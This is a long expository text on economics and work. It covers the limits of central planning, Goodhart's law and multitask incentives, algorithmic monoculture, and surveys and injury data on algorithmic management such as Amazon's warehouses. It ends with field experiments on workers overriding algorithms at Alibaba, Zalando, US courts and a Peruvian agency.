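Economies also involve all-or-nothing choices, which linear programming cannot represent. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and fuel however few passengers it carries, and no plan can include half a flight. Problems with such choices can be far harder to solve than linear programs. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports a new algorithm for 3-SAT, the standard example of a hard problem with yes-or-no choices, which beats a limit that researchers had assumed since 1999. Its running time still grows far faster than any polynomial,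 so the worst cases with millions of choices remain infeasible, though the problems planners meet may be easier.

Even with unlimited computing power, planners would lack reliable data about every factory. They would also need weights for comparing goods, such as how many towels are worth one more nappy. Shalizi doubts that any person or committee could work out such weights for millions of goods, and if people voted on a summary of the plan, officials would still have to fill in the details. A firm avoids most of this difficulty because it can aim at profit. For this reason Shalizi thinks planning works within limited domains, which will expand as computers improve. He adds that markets also weight people's needs, since a hungry person's need counts only if the person has money.

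Hayek's argument therefore does not rule out central planning within a warehouse. A warehouse has one owner, one main aim and sensors on most of its shelves, and its managers can see a shortage within minutes.

### When pay depends on the measure

The second argument applies even to a small, well-equipped workplace. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the Bank of England economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when officials use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The French window tax, which led peasants to build with fewer windows, is an early case.

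Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) why this happens at work. They assume that a worker has several tasks and limited attention, that the employer can measure some tasks better than others, and that the worker would do a reasonable amount without a bonus. A strong reward for the tasks that are easier to measure then draws attention away from the rest.

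Suppose a warehouse picker has eight hours to divide between speed, *s*, and care, *c*. The work is worth *s* × *c*, because work that is fast but breaks everything, or careful but never finished, is worth nothing. The employer can measure only speed. On a flat wage, the picker divides the day evenly. With a bonus for speed, the picker spends seven hours on speed and one on care, out of pride or to avoid an obvious disaster.

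| Hours on speed | Hours on care | Measured result | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The measure rises from 4 to 7 while the value falls from 16 to 7. The employer may have had good evidence for choosing speed. Before the bonus, pickers who divided six, eight or ten hours evenly would have had speeds of 3, 4 and 5 and produced values of 9, 16 and 25. Speed would have predicted value perfectly, and the predicted value at a speed of 7 would have been 49.

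The effect also depends on the size of the reward. Moving one hour from care to speed reduces value by only 1 unit, but moving three reduces it by 9. A mild bonus may do no harm, and it may do good if it also persuades people to work longer.

The argument depends most on what workers do without the bonus. A picker on a flat wage who idles for two hours and divides the other six evenly still produces 9, more than with the bonus. The flat wage is better as long as the picker works more than about 5.3 hours. But Taylor recalled machinists who held output to a third of a good day's work. In this example, a third of a day would produce less than 2, and the speed bonus would be much better. Taylor and his critics may therefore have disagreed less about incentives than about how much people work when nobody is timing them.

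Holmström and Milgrom showed that when an unmeasured task is essential, the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonus. An employer can also put hard-to-measure tasks into a separate job, so that an inspector, for example, is not paid by the piece.

Measuring more tasks is another solution, and it may be why the Indian textile plants, which recorded defects as well as output, improved on both. Software makes the extra measurement much cheaper. A warehouse system can count broken items and wrong addresses as well as picks per hour. Workers then have reason to neglect whatever the system still does not record, such as helping a new colleague or reporting a loose shelf.

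### One rule for ten plants

Scott worried that one pest could destroy an entire single-species forest. The same reasoning applies to factories that share a decision rule. Suppose each of ten factories has a serious failure in one year out of ten. If each follows its own rules, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is one in ten billion. If they share one rule and fail exactly when it does, the chance is one in ten.

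| | Ten separate rules | One shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a year | 1 | 1 |
| Years with no failure at all | 35 per cent | 90 per cent |
| All ten plants fail together | Once in ten billion years | Once in ten years |

The average loss is the same, so the shared rule is worse only if ten failures at once do more than ten times the harm of one. They often do, because working plants make up for those that fail. Hayek credited the steady flow of goods partly to "B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver", but B cannot step in if the same fault has stopped it too.

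The shared rule also looks better most of the time. Over a five-year trial, it has a 59 per cent chance of producing no failure, compared with about half of one per cent for ten separate rules. A head office that compared the two over five years would probably choose the shared rule.

Independence is an extreme assumption, and a small departure from it changes the result greatly. If a common fault stops all ten plants once a century, and their other failures remain independent, all ten fail together about once a century, which is a hundred million times as often as with complete independence. Companies that buy different AI models may also be exposed to common faults, because developers train the models on much of the same text. Researchers have started to measure how often language models make the same mistakes.

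A shared rule has advantages that the table leaves out. Engineers can correct a fault everywhere at once, and they may have the budget to write a better rule than any single plant could. If sharing cut the failure rate from one year in ten to one in a thousand, most owners would accept the risk.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) identifies a different harm, which can occur without any disaster. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants, and each can rank them with its own evaluators or with a shared algorithm. Even when the algorithm is more accurate than either firm's evaluators and each firm has an incentive to adopt it, the two firms together may hire weaker applicants than if both had used their own evaluators.

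An example with made-up numbers shows how. Two firms each want to hire one of three applicants. One applicant is outstanding, and the other two are equally ordinary. Each firm's interviewer ranks the outstanding applicant first half the time and last otherwise. The algorithm ranks that applicant first 70 per cent of the time and last otherwise. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first, and the other takes the highest remaining name on its own list.

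If both firms use interviewers, one of them hires the outstanding applicant 75 per cent of the time, so each firm hires that applicant 37.5 per cent of the time. A firm that switches to the algorithm raises its own chance to 52.5 per cent and cuts its rival's to 32.5. The rival can raise its chance to 35 per cent by switching too, but the outstanding applicant is then hired only 70 per cent of the time. The overall rate falls because a second firm using the same list repeats the first firm's mistake, which a separate interviewer would often have caught.

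This happens only when the algorithm's advantage is moderate. In the example, its accuracy must be between about 67 and 75 per cent. Above that range, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm, and below it, one firm does better to keep its interviewer. Applicants have another reason for concern, because anyone the algorithm wrongly ranks last will be ranked last by every firm that uses it.

### High-tech modernism

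The German foresters sorted trees into five sizes because their assistants could carry only so many kinds of nail. Machine learning does not have that limit. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) give the name "high-tech modernism" to the use of machine learning to classify people and organise social and economic life. They think it differs in three ways from the high modernism Scott described.

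Machine learning discards much less information than an old bureaucracy did. Netflix, for example, places its viewers in more than two thousand "microcommunities", where a bureaucracy might have had ten categories. The categories also adapt, since each film a viewer watches can move that viewer to another group or change the groups themselves. People usually cannot see the categories they are sorted into.

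Until the 1970s, American lenders openly used race, sex, marital status and neighbourhood to decide who got credit. When the law banned this, they turned to individual scores. Some later systems used machine learning on much weaker signals, such as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. People could find a redlined district on a map and organise against it, but people with poorly charged phones do not know that they have anything in common. Farrell and Fourcade think this removes a check on earlier bureaucracies. People who knew how officials had classified them could argue, refuse or change their behaviour, and officials sometimes had to revise the categories.

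Richer data weakens Scott's claim that simplification discards what matters. It has less effect on his claim about forcing reality to match the model, because it does not change what the owner wants. A forester with a scanner could record the height, health and lean of every trunk in Saxony. If the forester valued only timber, the crew would still clear away the dead wood, and the soil would still decline. Farrell and Fourcade make a similar point about platform companies, whose systems track users closely but serve whatever goal the company has set, such as keeping people scrolling.

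Language models are harder to place in Scott's scheme. In the essay *High Modernism made our world*, Farrell (2024) argues that they are not techne, because nobody can state their knowledge as rules, and not metis either. He leaves open whether they can capture the tacit knowledge that Scott and Hayek valued.

### Can AI carry local knowledge to the centre?

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI weakens Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot. Their reasons are that AI can turn local knowledge into data that others can store, move and own, and that it can process far more of this data than a head office could before. They expect control to become more concentrated as a result.

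Their argument draws on a theory of why firms own things. No contract covers every situation, so it matters who has the right to decide in the cases it leaves out. A saleswoman's feel for her customers is in her head, so the firm has to give her some freedom if it wants her to use it. The firm owns a system trained on recordings of her calls, and if that system can do much of what she does, the firm needs her judgment less. In the depot example, head office can now predict the number of drivers to within one, and the managers lose the decision.

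Evidence from a call centre supports part of this. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The assistant had learned from past conversations, especially those of the most successful workers. Workers solved about 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced workers gained the most, while the best became slightly faster but their quality fell a little. A central system therefore seems to have passed on skills that the best workers might not have been able to explain, but the workers using it still decided what to say.

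Hayek's examples are the easiest for software to handle. An app can track every half-empty van in a city without waiting for a shipper to notice one. The best replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concern knowledge that does not exist until somebody acts, people who change once a system predicts their behavior, and people who have reason to withhold what they know.

Hayek later described competition as a discovery procedure, in which people find things out by trying them. A shipper learns that a merchant will take the spare space at half price only by making the offer. Even a perfect record of how workers at the NUMMI car plant already worked could not have produced the improvements they suggested. If software prescribes every step, workers have fewer chances to try anything else, and the system has less to learn from. But software can run its own experiments. A reader of Farrell's essay pointed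 out that start-ups tinker on a small scale to find out what users do, then build on what works. This is easy with a web page's layout and much harder with running a furnace, where a failed experiment can kill someone and only the operator notices the odd noise.

Prediction can also change what it predicts. The philosopher Ian Hacking, whom Farrell and Fourcade quote, argued that the way institutions classify people may change how they feel and behave. If borrowers learn that lenders look at battery levels, they will charge their phones, and the signal will lose its predictive value. A lender can retrain the system or keep the signal secret. Secrecy protects the measure from Goodhart's law, but it prevents a borrower from pointing out a mistake. The hidden categories that Farrell and Fourcade criticise may therefore be partly a technical necessity, and a firm that publishes its criteria has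 to accept that people will try to meet them with little effort.

Shalizi notes that people will lie to planners about what they can produce, and he knows of no good mathematical way to deal with this. Since the 1970s, however, economists have shown that planners can often get people to report honestly, but only by letting those who hold the information keep a share of the gain.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's systems might avoid the problem by monitoring work instead of asking workers about it. But workers who know they are being monitored can hide better methods as well as facts. A warehouse picker who finds a quicker route has little reason to use it if the system will then cut everyone's allowed time. Taylor's machinists held back for the same reason, whereas NUMMI's workers shared their ideas after the company promised to avoid layoffs.

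## Surveys and injury records from workplaces run by software

Hoxie had to visit shops to learn how employers used the stopwatch. Software now does much of the timing, and since 2024 researchers have surveyed thousands of managers and workers about it. The surveys cover far more workplaces than Hoxie could see, but they rely on what people say about their own jobs and decisions. Injury records from American warehouses are a useful second source because employers must report injuries to the government regardless of what anyone thinks of the software.

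### How common the software is

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, ran the first representative multi-country survey of employers on algorithmic management. For *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), the polling company Ipsos interviewed 6,047 mid-level managers at workplaces of 20 or more people in the summer of 2024 about 15 kinds of tool. Four give instructions, for example by setting shifts. Seven monitor such things as work speed, location or the tone of phone calls. The other four set targets, reward good performance, punish poor performance or rank workers on a leaderboard.

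| Managers whose firm uses software to | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do any of the 15 things | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Instruct workers | 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitor workers | 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluate workers | 90% | 35% | 11% |
| Punish poor performance | 67% | 4% | 1% |

The countries differ less in whether firms use such software than in what they use it for. A French firm whose software draws up the rota counts as an adopter, and so does an American firm whose software scores calls and disciplines staff automatically. In *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, the OECD attributes the high totals to its broad definition, which includes software that collects data about workers without processing it. Many of the tools counted are not AI.

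The American figures may also be too high because some managers said yes to most questions. According to the OECD's *AI and work*, 76 per cent of American managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools, while European firms most often had three to five. Nobody checked the managers' answers against the software. Another possible explanation is that American employers buy these functions together in one package.

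Employees report much less of it. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, surveyed them in 2024. According to its report *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), computer programs monitor the performance of 19 per cent of EU employees, allocate tasks to 18 per cent and set the working hours of 10 per cent. This need not contradict the managers' reports. If two-thirds of firms had a monitoring tool and each used it on 28 per cent of its staff, it would cover 19 per cent of employees. Some employees may also not know that software is monitoring them.

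*EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports a third survey, from October 2026, of small, medium-sized and slightly larger firms in the EU. The survey was a Eurobarometer, one of the European Commission's regular polls. It found that 42 per cent of the firms used AI or algorithmic management, and 49 per cent did not trust such systems with decisions about staff. Together, these figures do not show that firms are handing personnel decisions to software they distrust, because the 42 per cent includes firms that use AI only to deal with customers, the most common purpose. Of the users, 36 per cent monitored performance, which is about 15 per cent of all the firms. Most users called their use limited and experimental, and firms described only 2 per cent of decisions as fully automated.

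### What managers say about it

In the OECD survey, 60 per cent of managers said the software had improved their decisions, mainly because they had more information, could decide faster and had more freedom to decide for themselves. Managers also reported being more satisfied with their own jobs.

Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used the software had nevertheless seen at least one problem with it. The most common, at 28 per cent, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision. Twenty-seven per cent had trouble following the software's logic, and the same share thought it did not adequately protect workers' physical and mental health.

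The reported gains are weaker evidence than the worries. Managers can easily tell whether decisions have become faster, but judging whether they have become better requires knowing their outcomes, which the survey did not measure. Managers who cannot follow the software's logic are also less likely to notice its mistakes. American managers commonly thought that the software reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no change or more bias. This may be because the software differs between countries or because managers' attitudes do, and the survey data cannot separate the two explanations.

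### Strain and exhaustion

Eurofound compared employees whose work was monitored, assigned or scheduled by software with employees whose work was not. The first group reported heavier demands of almost every kind, especially in the amount and speed of their work. They also reported more "job strain", meaning that a job's demands exceed the resources for meeting them, such as freedom to make decisions and support from colleagues.

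Of the three uses of software, monitoring had the clearest connection with poor health and well-being. Employees with strained jobs were more exhausted, less engaged and more likely to find that work interfered with family life if software also monitored their performance. The combined difference was a little larger than strain and monitoring would each predict separately. Software that assigned tasks made no such difference, and automated scheduling may have eased strained jobs slightly. A nurse, for instance, might welcome a program that shares out night shifts evenly but resent one that times each visit to a patient.

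Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found a similar pattern in a separate survey of the 27 EU countries. Workers under algorithmic management had less autonomy, less chance to take breaks and more stress, and the association was strongest where software set the method and pace of work. By contrast, managers surveyed by the OECD said the software gave them more autonomy, a shift from workers to managers that Taylor intended.

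None of these comparisons shows that the software caused the strain, because employers choose which jobs to monitor. Suppose there are 100 hard jobs, in which 60 per cent of workers are strained, and 100 easy jobs, in which 20 per cent are. Employers monitor 50 of the hard jobs and 10 of the easy ones, and monitoring has no effect on strain. Of the 60 monitored workers, 32 (53 per cent) are strained, compared with 48 (34 per cent) of the 140 others. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people in the same occupation, but two call centres can be very different places to work. Surveys of people in work also miss those who have quit because of the strain, which would make the software look less harmful than it is.

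Experiments avoid the first problem, since the researcher decides whom to monitor. In 2022 two teams of psychologists published meta-analyses, which pool many studies, including some experiments. Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples with about 23,000 people, and Rudolf Siegel and colleagues combined 70 samples. Both found that electronic monitoring was associated with slightly more stress, and neither found an overall gain in performance. Siegel and colleagues put the correlation at 0.11 for stress and −0.01 for performance, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With a correlation of 0.11, about 55 per cent of monitored workers would fall into the more stressed half of the workforce, compared with about 45 per cent of unmonitored workers.

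Monitoring therefore has a small effect on stress on average, and its benefit to employers is also small. The average benefit may be near zero because gains in the work employers measure are offset by losses in the work they don't, as Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model predicts. The average may also combine firms that use the records to help workers with firms that use them to cut the time allowed for each task. Ravid and colleagues found that workers viewed monitoring more favorably when it was open and less intrusive, although it still raised their stress.

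Workers can welcome AI that helps them do their jobs but dislike being monitored by it. In OECD surveys of finance and manufacturing in seven countries, four in five workers who used AI said it had improved their performance, and three in five said they enjoyed their work more. But among workers who said their employer collected data in connection with AI, 62 per cent in finance and 56 per cent in manufacturing felt more pressure to perform.

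### Injuries in Amazon's warehouses

Amazon's American warehouses employ more than 700,000 people, and software there records how many items each worker handles in an hour and how long the worker goes without handling one. In December 2024 the Democratic-led staff of the US Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, chaired by Bernie Sanders, published *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"*, an investigation based on injury records, some of the company's own studies and 135 interviews with workers.

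American employers must record every work injury that needs more than first aid, or that leads to time off or lighter duties. Regulators calculate the injury rate by multiplying the number of injuries by 200,000, roughly the hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year, and dividing by the hours worked. In 2023 the rate was 6.5 per 100 workers at Amazon and 4.8 in American warehouses generally.

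Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses of 1,000 or more employees, where injury rates are higher.

| Year | Amazon's warehouses | All large warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.0 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 5.4 |

The committee's staff objected that this mostly compares Amazon with itself, since Amazon employs nearly 80 per cent of workers in warehouses of that size. They calculated that Amazon's injury rate was nearly double that of all other warehouses in every year from 2017 to 2023.

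The objection is fair, but the figures are hard to reconcile. If Amazon's large warehouses had the company's average rate of 6.5 in 2023, the other large warehouses would need a rate of about 1 to bring the average down to 5.4, and few warehouses are that safe. Either Amazon's large warehouses are safer than its small ones, or the two government sources that the staff combined do not match. Amazon's rate was higher than the industry's by either comparison, but the size of the difference is less certain.

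Amazon replied that its injury rate had fallen by 28 per cent from 2019 to 2023 while its deliveries became faster, the opposite of what the committee's argument would predict. It attributed the speed to a redesigned network that keeps goods closer to customers. This explanation is reasonable, but it means faster delivery is poor evidence of how fast each worker has to move, which is what the committee was investigating. Starting from 2019 also makes the fall look larger, because the injury rate that year was 24 per cent higher than in 2017. Measured from 2017, the fall is about 10 per cent.

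Almost all of the improvement since 2019 came in 2020. During the pandemic, Amazon stopped disciplining workers who missed their speed targets and gave them more time off. An internal team, Project Soteria, studied both changes, found that each was associated with a lower risk of injury, and asked to keep them. Senior managers refused, citing the effect on productivity and on-time delivery. They then told the team to look for ways to raise productivity without raising injuries. Two years later the team again linked speed to injuries and recommended a slower pace, but the company rejected the recommendation.

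This is the closest thing to a test of the sanctions themselves in these records, because Amazon stopped punishing slow work for a while. The test is imperfect because the pandemic also changed what people bought, who worked in the warehouses and perhaps who reported an injury. Amazon says its economists found the study flawed and the company never used it. A second internal team suggested that the injuries reflected workers' "frailty".

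Amazon's strongest evidence is a court case in which a judge cancelled Washington State's citations against the company for ergonomic hazards. After six weeks of testimony, the judge ruled that the state had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous, and Amazon says the decision survived an appeal. The ruling does not prove that the pace was safe, but the judge heard both sides, whereas the committee relied heavily on workers who had come forward with complaints, partly because Amazon gave it only 285 documents.

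The software can also reduce injuries. Amazon says that its programs now direct workers to shelves between shoulder and mid-thigh height, and that this cut the average load on the lower back by 5 per cent and on the shoulder by 7 per cent. The committee's figures end in 2023. Any fall in Amazon's injury rate since then may partly reflect the general trend, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private industry nonfatal workplace injuries and illness down in 2025* reports a third consecutive fall across American private firms.

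### Taylorism in software

In *Taylorism and AI's shared sales-pitch* (2026), Cory Doctorow, a Canadian-British novelist and technology critic, argues that Taylorism was bad for business as well as for workers. In his account, Taylor's consultants set impossible quotas, refused to talk to the workers they timed, and left them tired and injured. Owners bought the service anyway, he says, because they were afraid of a large workforce they could not watch. Doctorow believes that makers of workplace surveillance software, and now of AI, sell to the same fear.

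Hoxie's findings support Scott's complaint about arbitrary quotas, but not his claim that businesses did worse wherever Taylor's consultants went. Taylor also did not dismiss what workers knew. He wanted to collect it, and a system that learns from recordings of the best workers comes closer to doing that than his assistants could with a stopwatch.

Amazon's method of setting targets also differs from Taylor's. The company says it bases its expectations on what the team at each site achieves in a given week, so no engineer decides how long a task should take. This avoids some of the guesswork Hoxie criticised. But if most people on a site hurry, next week's expectation may rise for everyone, so they have much the same reason to hold back as Taylor's machinists had.

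Some of Scott's four claims apply to workplaces run by software better than others. His claim that simplification discards information clearly holds. Amazon's system counts items and idle minutes, so a worker who stops to move a package off a walkway may look much like one who is resting.

There is also good evidence that formal order depends on informal practice. Workers told the committee that they regularly skipped safety steps, such as using a ladder properly or asking a colleague to help with a heavy box, because they could not follow them and keep up. Amazon has written rules for both safety and speed, and workers meet the speed rules by quietly breaking the safety rules. They could stage a work-to-rule strike by following every safety step, which would slow the work.

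The evidence is much weaker for Scott's claim that forcing reality to fit the model destroys what kept it working. If the claim held in these workplaces, firms would eventually see falling output, more mistakes or breakdowns. Amazon made an operating profit of $36.9 billion in 2023 and was delivering faster than before. For now, the surveys and injury records better fit a simpler explanation, that work has become harder while output has held up, and employees suffer stress and sore backs as a result.

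However, fragility would be hard to see in this evidence. Eurofound asked about ordinary working weeks, and injury rates are yearly averages. Neither would show whether experienced staff could keep a warehouse running if the software failed, or how long an employer can keep replacing injured workers before running out of people to hire.

### Unions, laws and the power to refuse

If Scott is right that resistance limits the damage, the same software should do less harm where workers can object. Some evidence supports this. In *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026) found that digital monitoring and algorithmic management were associated with less autonomy and more intense work in central and eastern EU countries, while the effect on job quality in western ones was roughly neutral. They attribute the difference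 to western labour institutions.

This is plausible, but the two groups of countries also differ in wages, industries and the jobs that employers monitor. The comparison between the United States and Europe has the same weakness. The OECD attributes the difference in punishment by software to regulation, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*. But among the four European countries, all under the same EU law, the share of firms that used software to evaluate staff ranged from 27 per cent in Italy to 40 per cent in France.

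Managers' reasons for not using the tools are more direct evidence of resistance. Cost came first in every country. Staff resistance came second in the four European countries and Japan, while a lack of skills came second in the United States. Some employers therefore seem to expect opposition and to change their plans because of it, although managers may also find it convenient to blame staff.

Many workers lack a channel for objecting. In Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, 21 per cent of EU employees had neither formal representation nor workplace meetings where they could express their views. In the OECD survey, 63 per cent of firms said they consulted workers about the software. But firms mostly consulted managers, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a statement by TUAC, which represents trade unions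 at the OECD. TUAC also cites Nordic evidence that the harm is smaller where workers have real influence over company decisions. The results of a small OECD laboratory experiment on consultation (Milanez, 2025) are consistent with this.

A union can leave the software in place and limit what the employer does with it. The Teamsters' national contract with the parcel company UPS allows satellite tracking of drivers, but the company may not dismiss a driver on that evidence alone unless the driver has been dishonest. This limit weakens the link between measurement and punishment, which Amazon's experience in 2020 suggests may be the dangerous part. Where no contract exists, workers have to rely on regulators. Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* describes how union members at a New York warehouse won a state investigation after injuries there. By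 late 2024, four American states had also required warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas.

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for people who find work through apps. It gives them the right to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions, and to challenge decisions that affect their working conditions. These workers are among the most closely watched in Europe. WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026) summarises a survey of online platform workers in which three-quarters reported constant time tracking and half said the platform monitored their screens.

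Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) was still urging them to act two days before the deadline. On deadline day, the Commission asked governments to put the directive into law "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

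The directive does nothing for a warehouse employee with an ordinary contract. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, explain why other EU laws leave gaps. The AI Act sets requirements for some AI systems that employers use to manage staff, but a simple program that compares each worker with a fixed target may not count as AI. Data protection law governs how employers collect and use personal information, but an employer can obey it and still set an exhausting pace.

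Aloisi and De Stefano want the Commission's planned Quality Jobs Act to fill the gaps. They want it to require employers to assess a system's risks before and during use, suspend harmful systems and remain responsible for software they buy. They also want unions to bargain over the design of a system, because hearing about it shortly before installation gives workers no real influence. Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner in charge, hoped the Commission would adopt the act, with a chapter on algorithmic management, in early December. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on it. The Platform Work Directive took five years from the Commission's proposal to the deadline for national laws, so employees in ordinary jobs may have to wait until the early 2030s for the new rules.

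## Experiments on letting workers override the algorithm

Surveys can show that people have less freedom when software directs them, but not whether their work gets worse. In experiments that test this, a firm lets some workers override the software's recommendations, makes others follow them, and compares the results. This is the most direct test of Scott's claim about metis, because a worker who overrides the software is choosing practical knowledge over a formal rule. In most of the experiments, overrides made results worse on average, but the averages combine good overrides with bad ones.

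### Packers, merchants and recruiters

At warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, software tells packers which items go into which box and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, and that packing took longer when they did. They propose that in some cases, which they call "information deviations", the packer finds a better solution by using information the software lacks, perhaps that a padded coat will squash flat. In others, called "complexity deviations", the packer dislikes the instructions or can't follow them exactly. A tight fit saves cardboard but takes patience, so the packer may choose a larger box.

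The original algorithm's instructions were efficient on paper but did not account for how workers would carry them out. Sun and colleagues then used machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and designed a new algorithm that adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. Among the targeted packages, workers switched to a larger box 23.8 per cent of the time under the new algorithm and 29.5 per cent under the old one, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent.

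Kesavan and Kushwaha tested overrides of automated stock decisions at a car parts retailer in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020). Overall, the merchants' overrides significantly reduced profit. The merchants did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining products. This is probably because the software has years of sales figures for older parts but only a short record for parts for recent car models, while a merchant may know how many of those recent cars are on local roads.

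Recruiters also did badly. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but recruiters could still hire anyone they preferred. Half of the workers left within about 99 days, after weeks of paid training, so the firms were keen to hire people who would stay.

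Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a recruiter hired one applicant over another with a better colour, then divided the total by the largest number possible. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the recruiter hires one of each. The yellow applicant was hired over two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, because each would have been hired over three greens. The exception rate is therefore two out of six, or a third. The average rate was 22 per cent.

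Recruiters with an exception rate one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed 6 to 7 per cent less time. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about a quarter at sites with a typical exception rate, but by only about 9 per cent at sites one standard deviation above that. Hoffman and colleagues also followed some applicants whom recruiters had passed over and then hired in a later month. Among these, greens stayed 14 per cent longer, and yellows 12 per cent longer, than the reds chosen ahead of them. Greens stayed only about 4 per cent longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, a difference too uncertain to rely on.

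A recruiter might sensibly hire a more productive worker who is likely to leave sooner. But Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that exceptions raised output per hour at the six firms that recorded it.

This study was not an experiment, because it did not randomly assign which recruiters could make exceptions. The records also listed hires but not job offers, so a recruiter whose green applicants had all declined would look like one who had ignored them. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes it less likely that declined offers explain it.

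### Blocking price cuts at Zalando

Zalando, a large European online fashion shop, uses algorithms to set most of its discounts for each week and country. Its category managers, each responsible for a category such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace a discount with a deeper one. They follow fashion closely and may notice a trend before it appears in the sales data. But they set the same discount in every country, even where customers would pay more.

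*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that blocked these overrides for randomly chosen groups of products. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando. The first experiment, which the managers did not know about, lasted 15 days and covered only the half of the overrides that the company's forecasts rated worst. The second lasted 13 days and covered the whole range.

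| Effect of blocking overrides | Overrides rated worst | All overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Up 30% | Up 14% |
| Sales | Down 65% | Down 39% |
| Revenue | Down 60% | Down 38% |
| Profit | Up 237% | No clear change |

The 237 per cent figure is so large partly because these products earned little to begin with, and some groups of them sold at a loss at the managers' prices. In the second experiment, Huelden and colleagues split the overrides into halves by forecast quality. Blocking the better half reduced profit, while blocking the worse half seemed to raise it, though the increase was within the margin of error.

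Zalando could therefore use its software to screen overrides and let through only the promising ones. But the screen relies on the forecasts that the manager is disputing. If a manager spotted a trend that the forecasts missed, the software would rate the override poorly and block it when the manager's knowledge was most valuable.

Huelden and colleagues explain the good overrides mainly by the pricing algorithm's safety limits, rather than by trends. Managers can exceed these limits, which include a maximum price change from one week to the next. The best overrides were probably cases in which the software's forecasts also supported a deeper cut but the limits prevented it. This is a good reason to keep a person with the authority to break a rule, but it is not evidence of metis. Two weeks is also a short time over which to judge a price cut in fashion, since a cut that loses money in March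 may leave the firm with fewer unsold coats in May.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial and can overrule an algorithm's recommendation. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so Angelova and colleagues developed statistical methods to evaluate the judges' decisions without that information. They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 per cent did better.

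A field experiment in Peru found the reverse. In 2023 the country's environmental enforcement agency had a backlog of cases against firms suspected of violations. Each case lapses unless the agency finishes it within nine months of bringing charges, or twelve with an extension. Team leaders had always distributed the cases among legal analysts as they saw fit, and the agency wanted an algorithm to take over. The algorithm gave each analyst a list of cases based on each case's complexity, deadline and expected working time.

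In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave 56 analysts lists of cases from the algorithm and 39 analysts lists from their managers. By the end of the year, analysts had finished 44 per cent of the cases that managers assigned and 38 per cent of those that the algorithm assigned. After adjusting for differences in cases and analysts, the gap was 5 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7 times in 100, and without most of the adjustments the gap is smaller than its margin of error. They found no difference in fines or in how often firms appealed.

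The managers had tended to give complex cases to more experienced analysts. On their lists, a case was about 15 percentage points more likely to be complex if it went to an analyst with more than five years of legal work experience. On the algorithm's lists, the difference was only 3 points. Nearly all of the algorithm's shortfall came from complex cases.

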